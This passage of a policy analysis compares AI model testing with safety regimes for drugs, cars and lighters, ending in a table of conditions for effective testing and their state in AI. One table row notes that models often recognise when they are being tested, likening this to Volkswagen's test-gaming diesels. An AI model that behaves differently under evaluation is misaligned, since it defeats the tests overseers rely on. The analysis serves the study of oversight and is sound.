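Evidence from drugs and medical devices shows that strict rules can make products available later in one country than in another. But it doesn't show that strict rules weaken a country's own makers, because foreign companies must pass the same review to sell there. AI competition is different because a developer can use a powerful model for research or defence without selling it. Tests required only before public release would slow this competition very little, but they would miss the risks from internal use. Tests that covered internal use would slow developers more, so their supporters would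 need either an agreement with rival countries or good reason to think that the danger outweighs the lost time.

### Conditions for success and their state in AI

| Condition | Evidence from other products | State in AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The test predicts harm | Crash scores did so in head-on collisions between cars | No study has linked scores to harm |
| Researchers can count harm and use | US records of fatal crashes and registered cars | Incident records are patchy, and figures on use are mostly secret |
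| The test covers a large share of the harm | Disposable lighters were involved in nearly all the fires the rule addressed | Unknown, because the worst harms have not happened |
| Buyers care about the measured risk | Good crash ratings seem to raise sales | Likely for reliability, doubtful for harm to strangers |
| The product can't adapt to the test | Road tests exposed Volkswagen's diesel cars | Models often recognise tests when asked, but how often this changes their behaviour is unclear |
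| The tester chooses an ordinary sample | NHTSA buys its test cars from dealers | Possible for released models, but developers supply unreleased ones |
| Testers replace tests that nearly everyone passes | IIHS introduced harder crash tests | Testers do this, but some benchmarks last only months |
| Officials and makers agree on an endpoint | Drug trials measure effects on patients | None for general-purpose models |
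| An authority can refuse or withdraw approval | The FDA can do both | The EU can withdraw a model after release; US tests are formally voluntary |
| Testers don't depend on the maker, and someone checks their work | This combination produced more honest audits in Gujarat | Developers choose the embedded assessors; funding is unsettled and repeat checks are not routine |
| Outsiders can see the results | Crash ratings are public | The US centre has stopped publishing, and developers can remove evidence from some outside reports |
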